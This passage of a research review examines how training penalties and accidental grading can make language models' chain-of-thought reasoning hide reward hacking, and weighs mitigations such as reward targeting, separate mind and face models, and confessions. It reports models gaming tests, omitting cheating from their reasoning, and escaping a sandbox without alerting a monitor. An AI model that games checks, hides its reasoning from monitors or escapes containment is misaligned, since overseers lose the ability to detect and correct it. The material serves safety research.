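Its strength depends on how well the reasoning predicts the penalty. Suppose the agent always cheats, earns 1 from the tests, and loses 1 if its summary mentions the cheating. The summary mentions it 80% of the time when the reasoning plans it openly, but only 20% of the time when the reasoning is silent about it. Open reasoning then earns 0.2 on average and silent reasoning earns 0.8. If the agent initially uses each kind half the time, an update that shifts the log-odds by this difference reduces open reasoning from 50% to 35%. Five such updates would reduce it to about 5% if the summaries didn't change. But if the agent quickly learns to leave the cheating out of its summary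 after either kind of reasoning, both earn the same reward and the pressure disappears.

If the average penalty were the same after every chain of thought, the pressure on the reasoning would average out to zero. But the reasoning helps to predict the output, which is why a chain-of-thought monitor is useful and also why this pressure exists.

The other mechanism, parametric spillover, would remain even if gradients came only from the output tokens. The agent uses the same weights to write its reasoning and its summary, so learning not to mention cheating in the summary may also teach it not to mention cheating in the reasoning. If an update changes the weights by Δθ, the log-probability of a chain of thought z changes by approximately Δθ · ∇log π(z | x). This is zero only if the update is perpendicular to that gradient, which ordinary training does not ensure.

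### Stopping the penalty inside the policy

Drori and colleagues propose a mitigation for each mechanism. Reward targeting removes the penalty from the part of the update that trains the reasoning:

E[ r(o) · Σᵢ ∇log π(zᵢ | text before it) + (r(o) − c(o)) · Σⱼ ∇log π(oⱼ | text before it) ]

The other mitigation, mind and face, uses one model (the mind) to write the reasoning and another (the face) to write the output. Daniel Kokotajlo originally proposed it as "Shoggoth + Face". Because the models have separate weights, changes to how the face writes can't directly change how the mind reasons. But unless developers also use reward targeting, the mind still learns from the penalty on the face's output.

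| Method | Reward for reasoning tokens | Reward for output tokens | Same weights for both? | Spillover route left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | r − c | r − c | Yes | Both |
| Reward targeting | r | r − c | Yes | Parametric |
| Mind and face | r − c | r − c | No | Conditional |
| Both mitigations | r | r − c | No | Neither |

Unlike a stop-gradient on a probe, these mitigations block paths within the policy, after the checker has run. They also keep applying the task reward r to the reasoning, so the model can still learn reasoning that solves the problem.

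Reward targeting has a drawback, because developers sometimes want a penalty on the output to change the reasoning too. If the penalty is for giving dangerous advice, for example, developers may want the model to learn to think about the danger before answering. With reward targeting, the penalty can't directly reinforce that habit.

### Three tests of the mitigations

Drori and colleagues tested spillover in three settings, averaging ten runs for each method. In each setting, the model had to do something to earn the task reward but lost reward for showing it in the output. A monitor also checked the reasoning, but its results never affected training.

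In the first setting, Qwen3-8B had a puzzle to solve and access to a computer terminal. It submitted its answer to a Python script. The researchers had randomized the correct answer, so the model could find it reliably only by reading the script. One version of the output penalty applied when the model used the word "verifier", and the other when a language-model judge decided that the model had talked about reading the script. With either penalty, the model still nearly always submitted the correct answer, but its reasoning mentioned reading the script less often. Combining the two mitigations eliminated the spillover and kept the training reward high.

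In the second experiment, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and the penalty applied if its output included the fully expanded derivative. The expanded derivative disappeared from the reasoning too. The combined mitigations restored most of it at the same training reward. A reader pointed out, and the researchers agreed, that this isn't obfuscation, because the model had stopped the unwanted behavior, which was writing the expanded derivative. The experiment still shows that an output penalty can greatly change how a model reasons, which might matter if developers rely on the original kind of reasoning for monitoring.

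In the third setting, Qwen3-4B answered questions with randomized answers, so it needed a hint in the prompt to answer correctly. The penalty applied if its final output mentioned the hint. The model kept using the hint but mentioned it much less often in its reasoning. Each mitigation preserved the monitor's ability to detect use of the hint but reduced the training reward. With both mitigations, the monitor detected use of the hint about as well as it did without a penalty, but the training reward fell almost to zero.

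The mitigations therefore improved the tradeoff between monitorability and performance in two of the three settings, and only one of those two involved obfuscation. This is encouraging evidence for the researchers' account of how spillover works, but it doesn't show that developers can separate reasoning from output without losing too much performance.

The researchers didn't have to search for environments where the spillover happened. Whenever the output penalty worked and the task reward rose, the monitor detected less in the reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a July 2025 research note by members of the same team, had reported similar results with Qwen3-4B. When they penalized the phrase "ground truth" in the output, task performance didn't fall and the phrase almost disappeared from the reasoning too, although the model still got its answer from a variable with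 that name.

A language-model judge had a less clear effect in that project. After 10,000 episodes, models trained with its penalty passed 11 percentage points less often than models trained without it, which might mean that hiding the behavior lowered performance. The gap may shrink with more training, since a single run of 40,000 episodes reached a pass rate of 87% while the judge's score for the reasoning fell to 0.05.

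Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, cautioned in a comment on the research note that the cheating was easy and probably required little or no reasoning, and that the model trained on a single task and could learn tricks specific to it. The later paper used more tasks, but Shah's point about easy cheating still applies to much of the evidence. Drori and colleagues say their results are compatible with earlier work in which models didn't obfuscate reasoning they needed to write out. In their own experiments, the models left out steps they didn't need to write down, or wrote reasoning that contradicted what they did.

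The experiments also required the model to do what the output penalty discouraged it from showing. Ordinary training may involve fewer such conflicts. OpenAI describes a similar danger, in which a model reaches high-reward answers more easily by avoiding lines of thought that sometimes lead to bad answers. Yet monitorability held up in the two large training runs OpenAI measured. The small experiments therefore show that output penalties can damage the reasoning, but not how often this happens in large training runs.

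### Obfuscation on tasks the model never trained on

In 2026, another team tested whether spillover carries over to tasks not used in training. If it did not, developers could look for it in the training tasks. The team trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions with extra information, such as leaked scores or a user's opinion. They instructed the models in the system prompt to ignore this information but rewarded them for using it.

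There were four kinds of task:

- choosing an incorrect answer that had a high leaked score;
- agreeing with a user's stated belief;
- choosing incorrect code that passed a few leaked tests;
- choosing an immoral option that benefited the user.

The researchers trained each model on three kinds of task and tested it on the fourth, rotating which one they held out. They repeated the training with four random seeds. They mixed in 800 ordinary questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to limit other changes to the model. They also tested every model on a fifth task, in which a user states a false and dangerous medical belief and the model can agree or give the correct answer.

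Some runs penalized the model when its reasoning revealed the reward hacking. Others penalized it only when the summary it wrote for the user after reasoning did so. After both kinds of training, models kept reward hacking on held-out tasks while the CoT monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning, even on the medical task, although they had never trained on medical questions. Penalizing only summaries can therefore teach a model to leave misconduct out of its reasoning, including in a new subject.

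The near-zero detection rates come from graphs of the clearest examples among the four runs, so they show that the effect is possible but may overstate its usual size. The researchers also penalized summaries more strictly than reasoning, to imitate the heavier pressure that developers usually put on outputs. The experiment therefore can't show which penalty does more harm at equal strength.

The model might have learned only to avoid discussing whatever was inside the tags marking the extra information. To check this, the researchers removed the tags and wrote the information into the question as ordinary prose. In the reported tests of Qwen3-8B trained with a penalty on its reasoning, obfuscation still carried over to two of the four held-out tasks. It didn't carry over to the task about agreeing with the user's beliefs, and the results for the task with immoral options went in a different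 direction. The tags seem to explain some of the effect but not all of it.

Here too, the models could cheat without much reasoning. It would be more worrying if models learned to obfuscate on easy tasks and then did the same for misconduct that normally requires written planning. Nobody knows yet whether that happens, but if it does, penalties on easy tasks could deprive developers of useful evidence on hard ones.

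### Shorter reasoning

A penalty unrelated to misconduct can also change the reasoning. Developers pay for every token a model generates, so they have a reason to reward short answers and short reasoning. OpenAI lists limits on reasoning length among the ways RL could harm monitorability.

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a model that had to keep track of a series of coin flips while a length penalty pushed it to use abbreviations. Readers couldn't be certain what the abbreviations meant, and monitorability fell. The model needed to track the coins to answer correctly, but describing them clearly would have taken too many words to earn the full reward.

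But length penalties don't always make reasoning less informative. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, by Luc Feron and a collaborator, tested them on mathematics problems using the reward

R = accuracy × (1 − α · S((length − mean length) / standard deviation))

S is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The mean and standard deviation are those of the lengths of the correct answers to the same problem. If α is 0.4, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.8, and one that is a standard deviation shorter gets about 0.89. An incorrect answer gets 0, however short it is.

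The researchers then gave the models MMLU questions with hints and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. They counted the reasoning as faithful if it gave the hint as a reason for the answer. In Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, faithfulness rose as the length penalty shortened the models' reasoning. It also rose in length-penalized models from an earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, although that paper had reported a fall.

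The earlier paper had searched the reasoning for words such as "professor", which appeared in the hint. The new project used a language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The two measures differ when a model writes that a professor favors one answer, writes that it must decide for itself, and then adopts the professor's answer. The keyword search counts that as faithful, but the judge doesn't. When the researchers used the earlier paper's measure, they mostly reproduced its results. They also found that moving the hint to a different place in the prompt changed the measured rates a good deal.

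The models' short responses were already more faithful, so producing more of them under the length penalty would increase faithfulness by itself. The researchers estimated the size of this effect, and it left about 59% of the increase under the strongest penalty unexplained. They didn't find a convincing explanation for that remainder.

The penalty did have other drawbacks. The length-penalized Qwen3-4B counted the spelling mistakes in a text correctly 84% of the time, down from 94% before training, because it sometimes checked whole paragraphs instead of individual words. On some code-editing tasks, a version trained with a stronger penalty left out parts of the code it was supposed to copy unchanged. Although the models had become more open about using hints, a language model reading this version's reasoning couldn't tell that it would leave out code.

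These results also seem compatible with the brevity experiment on GPT-OSS-120B, in which the reasoning became less complete. A model can admit in one sentence that a hint influenced its answer, but it needs many to explain a long calculation, so a length penalty might preserve or even increase short admissions while removing the steps that a monitor needs for harder tasks. Developers would have to measure these effects separately, because one kind of faithfulness could rise while the other falls.

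### KL penalties that pull reasoning back toward the original model

A KL penalty also puts pressure on reasoning without judging what it reveals. For any particular response, the quantity that the penalty averages splits into two parts:

log[π(z, o | x) / π₀(z, o | x)] = log[π(z | x) / π₀(z | x)] + log[π(o | x, z) / π₀(o | x, z)]

The first part measures how far the reasoning has moved from what the reference model π₀ would write. If π₀ rarely plans to cheat, the policy loses some reward when it openly plans to cheat. The penalty for cheating code is separate, so the policy may stop writing out its plans to cheat but still write the cheating code.

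In a preliminary investigation in 2026, researchers trained Olmo-3-32B on programming problems, fewer than 2% of which it could solve. They told the model about flaws in the test environment, asked it not to exploit them, and rewarded it for passing the tests. It learned to exploit them anyway. In all three runs with a KL penalty, its reasoning mentioned the cheating less often than without the penalty. Qwen2.5-32B's reasoning often left out the cheating even without a KL penalty, and did so nearly 100% of the time with one.

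The penalty had a weight β of only 0.02 and supplied about 2–3% of the total loss. An example shows why that might be enough. Suppose the reference model plans to cheat in 0.1% of its responses and writes cheating code in half of those. After ordinary reasoning, it writes cheating code only 0.5% of the time. The table shows the KL divergence if the trained policy always cheats in one of these ways.

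| Reasoning before the cheating code | KL cost of the reasoning | KL cost of the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open plan to cheat | 6.9 | 0.7 | 7.6 |
| Ordinary reasoning | about 0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

At β = 0.02, the difference in total KL penalty is only about 0.05 of reward, while successful cheating received a reward of 4 in the experiment. Early in training, open plans have a large advantage because they lead to cheating code far more often. But once the policy writes that code after either kind of reasoning, both receive 4 and differ only in the small KL penalty. The penalty can then gradually remove the open plan, which no longer increases reward.

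If this explanation is right, a KL penalty on the output alone should favor open plans, because such plans make cheating code more probable under the reference model. The researchers tried this penalty, and it roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. This fits the prediction, but the remaining unfaithfulness shows that the explanation is incomplete. They also eliminated the problem by subtracting 0.5 from the reward whenever the reasoning was unfaithful, but that method grades the reasoning directly.

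KL penalties looked more helpful in the probe experiments of *The Obfuscation Atlas*, where strong enough ones helped keep policies honest. They may have helped because they prevented the deception, whereas the KL penalty in the programming experiment was too weak to stop the cheating and made it harder to see. The programming model also had almost no honest way to earn reward. The benefit of a KL penalty may therefore depend on whether it is strong enough to prevent the misconduct, so developers should check both how often a model cheats and how often the cheating is explicit in its reasoning.

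In the same investigation, models that openly reasoned about cheating behaved worse on other tests of alignment than models that cheated without mentioning it. The researchers suggest that open reasoning may lead a model to generalize more broadly from its cheating. If so, faithful reasoning makes a cheating model easier to catch but may also make it behave worse in other situations, which is another reason to fix the environment and not rely on the monitor alone.

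### Rewarding a separate confession

Developers can train the model to produce another source of evidence instead of trying to protect its reasoning. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking first answers the user. A system message then asks it for a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and reports any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

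A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score trains only the confession and does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a programming test can therefore keep the reward for passing and earn more by admitting what it did. This is similar to reward targeting, because each reward trains only its own part of the response.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, it broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 11% of its misconduct.

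Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward. A model with a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader will earn more by trying to fool the grader. But even if it could also fool the confession judge half the time, it would earn more by confessing honestly, as long as the judge accepted honest confessions more than half the time. A model that cheated can point to exactly what it did, which is easier for the judge to check than a whole answer.

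They tested this by using the same weak judge for answers and confessions. The model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures.

This result suggests that dishonesty in the answers didn't spread to the confessions. But there was no comparison run with the same training on answers and none on confessions, so the model might have confessed just as well without confession training. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions when they examined its mistaken confessions from before and after. The improvement may therefore have come from more careful checking, which is useful but doesn't show that the method can make a dishonest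 model honest. In a small reproduction with Qwen3-8B, most mistaken confessions disappeared when the prompt required the model to count every word.

The separation is also incomplete because the same weights produce both the answer and the confession, so training on either one could still change the other through parametric spillover. Barak and colleagues see the shared weights as an advantage, since the confessing model can use the activations from its original answer and may have information that an outside monitor can't see. Mind and face gives up this access to prevent spillover, and nobody has shown how to get the full benefit of both the access and the separation.

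Other researchers tested the separation in models more prone to lying. They trained a model to be honest in a marked part of its response, and sometimes also trained it to lie about the same questions in its ordinary answers. The lies appeared in the marked part too. None of these attempts worked better than training the model to be honest in general and adding the marked part only when the model was used. Training on honest reports did raise the average rate of honesty from 27% to 52% across five new tests, but the separate channel didn't seem to be the reason.

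Confessions may also fail when misconduct is subtle. One critic imagined a judge with a 0.1% chance of noticing an omission from a confession and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest confession and marking it wrong. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the model scores better by leaving the misconduct out. Honesty would score better only if the penalty for a discovered omission were more than 50 times the penalty for a misunderstood confession. OpenAI's researchers replied that they were exploring giving the judge more computing power and penalizing omissions heavily. These changes would help most when the judge has some realistic chance of finding the misconduct.

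For now, confessions work better as an addition to chain-of-thought monitoring than as a replacement. When Barak and colleagues compared them on OpenAI's monitorability tests, a monitor given the confession often did worse than one given the chain of thought, although confessions helped in some cases. Many of those tests asked whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, which confessions aren't designed to report. Confessions work even when a model writes no chain of thought, but they may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

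## How much pressure it takes to do damage in released models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally put pressure on the reasoning of models they later released. Deliberate experiments have mostly used small models and short training runs, so these accidents provide rare evidence about frontier models. The evidence is hard to interpret because the companies rarely trained a second copy of the model without the mistake.

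### Reasoning exposed at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. A technical error gave the reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of its RL episodes. These episodes all involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

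The 8% measures exposure rather than pressure. A program that receives the whole transcript but checks only the final answer puts no direct pressure on the reasoning. In some cases, though, the exposed reasoning went to reward models trained on preferences, which could have responded to how it read.

Redwood Research counts two earlier incidents. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was visible to its graders, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this. A separate error in training Opus 4.6 exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic noticed that error, and Redwood argues that the company should then have changed its procedures enough to prevent the larger incident.

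Redwood thinks an inspector who knew what to look for could have found the larger error by reading 100 random inputs to the reward code. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning, the chance that 100 of them contain none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. But the same inspection would have found the smaller error at most 1% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would require reading about 30,000 inputs. For errors this rare, Redwood suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a transcript and checks whether the reward changes. The test also distinguishes exposure from pressure, since a reward that doesn't depend on the reasoning will stay the same. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

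Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. In its tests of the finished model, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase didn't hurt performance on mathematics problems, which suggests that the model wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words. Another test, SHADE-Arena, measures whether a model can complete a secret side task without alerting a monitor. On attempts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Another test of the same kind showed little change.

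The rise on SHADE-Arena can't be attributed to the error. Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6, and that would probably have helped it with secret tasks even without the error. Opus 4.6 had also been trained with the same error, so the difference between the two models doesn't measure the error's effect.

### OpenAI's checks after accidental grading

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had been able to read the reasoning of several released models during RL, from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found this by checking past training runs with an automated system it had built to detect such grading. Redwood had earlier praised the company for seeming to have avoided this mistake.

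Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI sent Redwood a draft of its findings and added information in response to criticism. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories, which are complete records of the model's attempts at a task. OpenAI then looked for damage in three ways.

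OpenAI compared a grader that could see the reasoning with one that couldn't. The two agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked access but had slightly different prompts. OpenAI also measured monitorability through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also deliberately graded reasoning in a set of experiments. All but one put pressure on more samples than the accident had in any released model, and the pressure didn't substantially change the properties that OpenAI measured.

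Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI that serious damage is unlikely. It says the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that learning of the grading would otherwise have added. It still sees perhaps a 3% chance that the grading taught the models not to mention power-seeking goals or other worrying things in their reasoning.

Redwood's confidence also depends on how far it trusts OpenAI. In several places OpenAI said something was fine without sharing the evidence. Redwood finds the case very reasonable if those statements are true, but not convincing to someone who suspects OpenAI of reporting selectively.

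### A rare penalty in a very large run

Redwood's remaining doubt comes from an invented example. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a misaligned, power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the trajectories that the affected grader scored, and that the grader lowered the reward in exactly those cases. The share of all trajectories that received this penalty would be

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or about 1 in 67,000. (Redwood's post prints 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high.)

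To turn that share into a number of attempts, we need the size of the run, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Redwood guesses that it may have used ten trillion tokens. If the average trajectory has 10,000 tokens, the run had a billion trajectories. The affected grader would have scored 15 million of them and penalized 15,000 for mentioning the goal. An academic experiment with 50,000 trajectories and the same percentages would contain fewer than one penalized case on average.

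How much would the model learn from this? Suppose each penalty lowers the log-odds of mentioning the goal by a small amount δ. As mentions become rarer, the grader has fewer of them to penalize, so the learning slows down. Let p₀ be the starting rate and K the number of penalties there would have been if the rate had never changed. The rate at the end of training is then approximately

p = p₀ / (1 + K·δ)

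| Effect of one penalty, δ | Rate of mentions after 50,000 trajectories | Rate of mentions after a billion trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.100% | 0.040% |
| 0.001 | 0.100% | 0.006% |
| 0.01 | 0.099% | 0.0007% |

The percentages are the same in both runs, but only the large one has enough penalties to suppress the mentions. Holding δ fixed may exaggerate the difference, because large runs usually average over more trajectories in each update, which reduces the effect of any single one. The calculation also leaves out other parts of training that might encourage or discourage the mentions.

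Redwood based its argument on the total amount of training. Even after scaling OpenAI's run down by the figure of 1.5 in 10,000, Redwood thought the remaining amount might exceed the RL in almost all research on how quickly monitorability degrades. The corrected figure weakens this claim. But the example is still worth taking seriously, because fifteen thousand penalized trajectories is roughly the size of the small experiments described earlier, in which penalties on outputs changed the reasoning within 10,000 to 40,000 episodes.

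OpenAI's checks could easily have missed an effect like this. Redwood thinks two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time. The penalties in its example would raise that to 3.1%, and researchers would need more than 200,000 trajectories per comparison to tell the two rates apart with much confidence. The monitorability score wouldn't have changed, because in the example the model stops mentioning its goals but otherwise reasons as before.

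A narrower test would be far more sensitive. OpenAI could search for reasoning that mentions misaligned goals, using trajectories from early in the run because successful suppression would leave few later examples. It could then have the grader score each case with and without the reasoning. If the grader behaved as in Redwood's example, a few dozen cases would show it. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered the example unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. Redwood accepts that the company may have read enough trajectories to notice mentions as frequent as 1 in 1,000.

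OpenAI's deliberate grading experiments help only if different properties of reasoning change at similar speeds. Redwood finds the experiments compelling for the properties tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but would like to see them repeated on rare statements about the model's goals, which might change under much less pressure or need much more.

Even in Redwood's example, a CoT monitor would probably catch the model when it tried to do damage, because the model would have learned only to stop mentioning its goals in general. But developers would lose evidence they could have used to discover the misalignment before any attempt. Redwood also worries that later models trained on this model's outputs could pick up the misalignment.

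### Monitorability and control during ordinary training

OpenAI took its monitorability score from *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier paper by its researchers. Some tests make one change to the prompt, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify how the model solved a problem, or whether its output has a certain property. The paper found that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that RL caused no material loss at the scales it studied. This provides a rough baseline for the accidents. If RL normally doesn't change the score much, a stable score during accidental grading suggests that the grading had no large effect on what the score measures.

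Monitorability tests measure what a model reveals. Researchers also measure controllability, how well a model can follow instructions about its reasoning. A model with little control over its reasoning would probably have trouble keeping something out of it.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a relevant word. The 13 models tested followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Their reasoning often included statements that they were failing to comply, but they continued to fail. Lee, He and colleagues' *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, which describes the same study, reports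 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 controlled its final output 61.9% of the time but its reasoning only 2.7% of the time.

Larger models had somewhat more control, but control declined with longer reasoning and with more RL. In a 7-billion-parameter open model from the OLMo 3 family, it fell more than tenfold over a run of RL on mathematics. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

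Models' control over their chains of thought later rose from this low level. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post about the GPT-6 Astra model that OpenAI released in September 2026, quotes figures from the company's own safety report. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking controlled only 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol controlled 16.1%, and Astra controlled 60.9%. Comparing reasoning of similar length matters because longer reasoning is harder to control and Astra tends to reason briefly. Tomek Korbak, who worked on the March study, reported that control had risen during Astra's RL, unlike in earlier models.

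In November, OpenAI researchers published a broader study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). They found that RL and training on model-generated data can both increase controllability, and that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning. They call controllability and this ability imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

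### Why RL lowered control in one study and raised it in another

The March and November findings are compatible if RL can have different effects in different settings. The OLMo model was trained on mathematics, and following instructions about the style of its reasoning wouldn't have helped it find the answers. The model may have lost an ability that its training never used.

Frontier models train on a much wider range of tasks. In an essay quoted in the post on Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that models increasingly mix reasoning with using tools and communicating with people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the line between supervised text and private reasoning. A model that learns to control what it writes to others might apply the same skill when it reasons. This explanation is plausible, but confirming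 it would require an experiment that varied the mixture of tasks.

Model-generated data could raise control even faster. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, fine-tuned open reasoning models on 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions. Control increased meaningfully on the test suite that supplied the instructions and on CoT-Control. So low control in a released model may depend on what its developers left out of the training data. Penalizing 240 trajectories might not do as much, because a penalty supplies only a single number, while a fine-tuning example shows the model every word it should write.

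Controllability can also rise without making ordinary reasoning less informative. CoT-Control tests whether a model can follow an instruction, such as leaving a word out of its reasoning. A model that can do this may still have no tendency to hide its plans. *Monitoring Monitorability* and the March study measured different things, so the first could be right that RL had done little harm even if controllability was about to rise.

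With Astra, however, both measures got worse. In OpenAI's standard tests, Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than that of earlier models, even when nothing in the test encouraged concealment. Monitors that could also see its actions still worked well in most of OpenAI's tests.

### The UK AI Security Institute's measurements

AISI has been tracking the same properties in frontier models before release. In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, gives the main figures.

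The clearest change was in what models can do without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. When Astra was released, OpenAI warned in its safety report that an earlier AISI estimate of this ability might be too high, because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

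Recent models were also better at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep it out over tens of thousands of words. AISI's report doesn't estimate how often models omit content without being told to.

AISI ran a simulated test of the weakest of several sandboxes, using a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. The monitor saw only actions. The model refused in 64% of episodes. Of the escape attempts it carried out, 45% succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These successes made up about 16% of all episodes. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complicated actions.

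AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. The tests compare a series of models that differ in size, data, architecture and training, so they can show that monitoring is getting harder but not how much of the change came from grading.

### Causes other than grading

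Better pretraining could make a model's written reasoning less informative even if no grader ever saw it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining, meaning they are less uncertain about the next token, can later do more without written reasoning. As this ability improves, models have to write out their steps on fewer problems.

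Architecture can have the same effect. Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique in which the network processes the same text several times before it writes the next token. This allows more computation between tokens. Pachocki said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and the company believes the technique did little to reduce monitorability.

OpenAI attributes Astra's decline mainly to its greater capability and says it put no direct pressure on the reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline was larger than earlier trends predicted, so something else must have contributed. The post suggests recurrent depth, undetected accidental pressure, or pretraining data that describes how AI companies monitor reasoning. It also points out that monitorability fell most on tests where honest reasoning could count against the model.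 That pattern is suggestive, but a capable model might also find those tests easier to do without writing out its reasoning.

The relationship with capability is also less regular than OpenAI's models alone would suggest. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any model available in October 2026. Nobody noticed when it came out because CoT-Control didn't exist yet. If an older model scores higher than newer, more capable ones, the way a company trains its models must matter too.

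Models can also inherit habits of reasoning from earlier models. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic says this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Removing graders from the latest run doesn't undo any habits inherited this way. A commenter on Redwood's review of OpenAI suggested that fine-tuning on reasoning might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, even if the model that wrote the examples was easy to monitor.

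Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models reveal significantly less of their thinking than OpenAI's did in spring 2026, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible. He thinks ordinary pressure on Claude's outputs spills over into its reasoning, because Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between the two and sometimes thinks in the output. He doesn't think the accidental exposure was the main cause. He expects this to affect mainly whether a model writes down thoughts it doesn't need to write, and to have less effect on its need for written reasoning on hard tasks.

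Redwood says in its review of OpenAI that spillover and inherited reasoning could easily have affected GPT-5.4 Thinking more than the accidental grading did. It therefore warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on keeping graders away from reasoning, because doing so might not keep the reasoning monitorable.

### What a control run adds

A control run repeats the training with one thing changed. Without one, a steady monitorability score can hide damage. Suppose grading lowers a model's score by four points while longer reasoning raises it by four. The score won't change, and the developer will conclude that the grading was harmless. If the score falls, the developer may blame accidental grading for damage done by better pretraining or a new architecture.

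OpenAI's repeated training of GPT-5.4 Instant avoids this problem for the average score, though it can't rule out the rare effects in Redwood's example. Anthropic could make a weaker comparison, because its error affected only certain kinds of task. A commenter on Redwood's post wondered whether Claude's control over its reasoning differs between those tasks and software engineering. If control had risen more on the exposed tasks than on others since the last unaffected model, that would be evidence that exposure mattered. But finding no difference wouldn't show exposure was harmless, since concealment learned on one kind of task can carry over to others.

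Google has come closest to isolating the effect of pressure on reasoning. In a passage quoted by Cheng, its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon describes a small training run, not used for any released model, that put direct pressure on the reasoning. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by a relative 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

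This is much better evidence about cause than a before-and-after measurement of a released model, because ordinary RL alone didn't produce the decline in the comparison run. But a single pair of runs can't show how much the result would vary if Google repeated them, and the two runs, though comparable, may have differed in other ways. They also don't show how little pressure would have been enough. To find out, a developer could start several copies from the same checkpoint and let the grader see the reasoning in 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of trajectories, with several runs at each level. It would then need to test for rare statements about the model's goals as well as for average monitorability. Using a small model would make this affordable, but it would need as many penalized trajectories as a frontier run for the rarest effects to appear.

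## Whether a held-out check stays independent

Most people in this debate would allow training on some checkers as long as developers keep another out of training. Kokotajlo's condition was that nothing used in training should be remotely similar to the held-out check, which leaves open what counts as similar. Two checkers may share blind spots from the start, so that one usually misses the same misbehavior as the other. Optimizing against one may also make the other less accurate.

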